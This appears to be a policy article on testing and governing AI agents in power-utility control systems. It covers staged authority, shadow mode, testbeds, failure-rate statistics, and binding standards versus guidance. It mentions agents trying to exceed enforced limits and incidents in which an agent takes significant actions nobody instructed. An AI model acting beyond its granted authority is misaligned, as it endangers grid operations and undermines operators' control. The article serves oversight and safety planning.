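- Configuration transfer changes one or more parts of the setup, such as the prompt or a tool, and measures the effect.
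- Limit discovery makes a scenario harder until the model fails.

A utility could use configuration transfer to see whether an alarm assistant gets worse when its vendor shortens the summaries. It could also use limit discovery, raising the number of alarms until the assistant starts to leave out important ones. If that happened at 200 alarms in ten minutes, the utility could have operators switch to the raw alarm list at 100. Such a test helps the utility decide where to set fixed limits, which a single benchmark score can't do, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

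Both testbeds are meant for utilities, vendors and laboratories, and the Department of Energy invites organizations to contact it about Stormbreaker. Neither announcement includes results for a particular model or a score that a model has to reach. The program behind the testbeds is mainly for security. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* divides the program into defending against AI-enabled attacks, using AI for defense, and protecting AI systems. A utility would still have to test a model for ordinary mistakes on its own equipment and procedures.

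### Evidence for each step up

Stewart and colleagues recommend starting in "shadow mode", in which the AI makes suggestions for some months while people continue to do the work. Operators then approve its recommendations, and it acts alone only later, in specific functions. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that testing should begin on separate test equipment, then move to realistic systems that aren't in production, before any trial in live operation. The table combines this advice with tests a utility could run itself.

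| New authority | Evidence to ask for | Reason to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Read plant data | Proof that the login can't write, and a list of everyone who can see the data | Data turns up somewhere unapproved |
| Draft | Good results on past cases with known answers, including storms | A new version does worse on the same cases |
| Act after approval | Several months in shadow mode, and a measured rate at which operators catch planted errors | Operators start to miss more planted errors |
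| Act within fixed limits | Enough clean trials for the possible harm, proof that the limits hold when the agent tries to exceed them, and a drill without the agent | The model, instructions or tools change, or too few people remain to take over |
| Act freely | No adequate test exists | |

Shadow mode is safe because the agent's choices are not carried out, but this also limits what the utility can learn. When the agent and the operator disagree, the utility sees only what happened after the operator's choice. Agreement doesn't show that the agent was right, since both may be wrong. A simulator can supply some of the missing evidence by simulating the agent's choice as well.

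At present, no number of trials can justify letting an agent use any tool for any purpose. The rule of three, which estimates an upper limit on the failure rate after a run of trials with no failures, only works when the trials are drawn from a defined set of cases. Engineers can describe the conditions an agent will face if it only adjusts one voltage setting, but they can't do so for an unrestricted agent, so its test results can't represent everything it might do.

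### Binding rules or guidance

Utilities can ignore every limit on authority in the two international guides, but guidance arrives faster than binding standards. The second guide came out five months after the first, while more than five years will pass between FERC's order for a network monitoring standard and the first compliance date. Stewart and colleagues expect AI adoption to outpace standards.

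But voluntary advice helps least when a utility has little influence over its vendors. Stewart and colleagues note that small utilities often can't persuade vendors to change a product. A binding rule would help them, because any vendor selling to regulated utilities would have to make compliance possible. Clear rules might even speed up adoption, since *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* says companies are reluctant to invest because regulatory guidance is lacking.

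The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, is preparing more detailed guidance. In April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will apply NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to sectors such as energy and water. The profile is to cover testing, fail-safe operation and the need for "deterministic behavior". "Deterministic" could mean that a model always gives the same answer to the same input, or that ordinary code always enforces the same limits. The second would be much more useful for language models. NIST's page, also titled *Concept Note*, invites people to join a community of interest and give feedback. NIST does not appear to have released a draft of the profile by early December 2026.

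Federal agencies have moved faster on AI incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents, though they may also apply to organizations that deploy them. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The agencies' definition of an incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, so an incident doesn't require an attacker. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", apparently because of an executive order of September 29, 2026. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page since updated, cites that order as the reason NASA changed its own wording.

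Bank regulation offers a compromise between new rules and voluntary advice. OCC (2026), a framework from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, gives examiners a common basis for judging how banks use AI, including risk tiers, human control and testing. NERC could give its regional auditors a similar list of questions about agents. But the auditors can find a violation only if a utility has broken a requirement, and no CIP requirement directly limits an agent's authority.

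A short binding standard would be better than a long one. It could require utilities to do the following for high- and medium-impact systems:

- keep a register of every AI agent that can write to them, with its permissions
- require approval for each action, unless something outside the model enforces fixed limits
- retest the agent after any change to its model, instructions or tools

These duties would still make sense after several new generations of models. The number of trials, the choice of scenarios and the acceptable failure rate should stay in guidance such as the NIST profile, because they depend on the task and will need frequent revision. A standard requiring 30,000 trials for every task would be excessive for a battery's charging schedule and could be too weak for a major substation.

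Even a short standard would probably take years to come into force. NERC can issue alerts more quickly. Utilities must respond to the more serious ones, although they don't have to adopt the recommended measures. NERC could use one of these alerts to ask each utility which AI agents can write to its control systems, who approved that access and what tests the approvers relied on.
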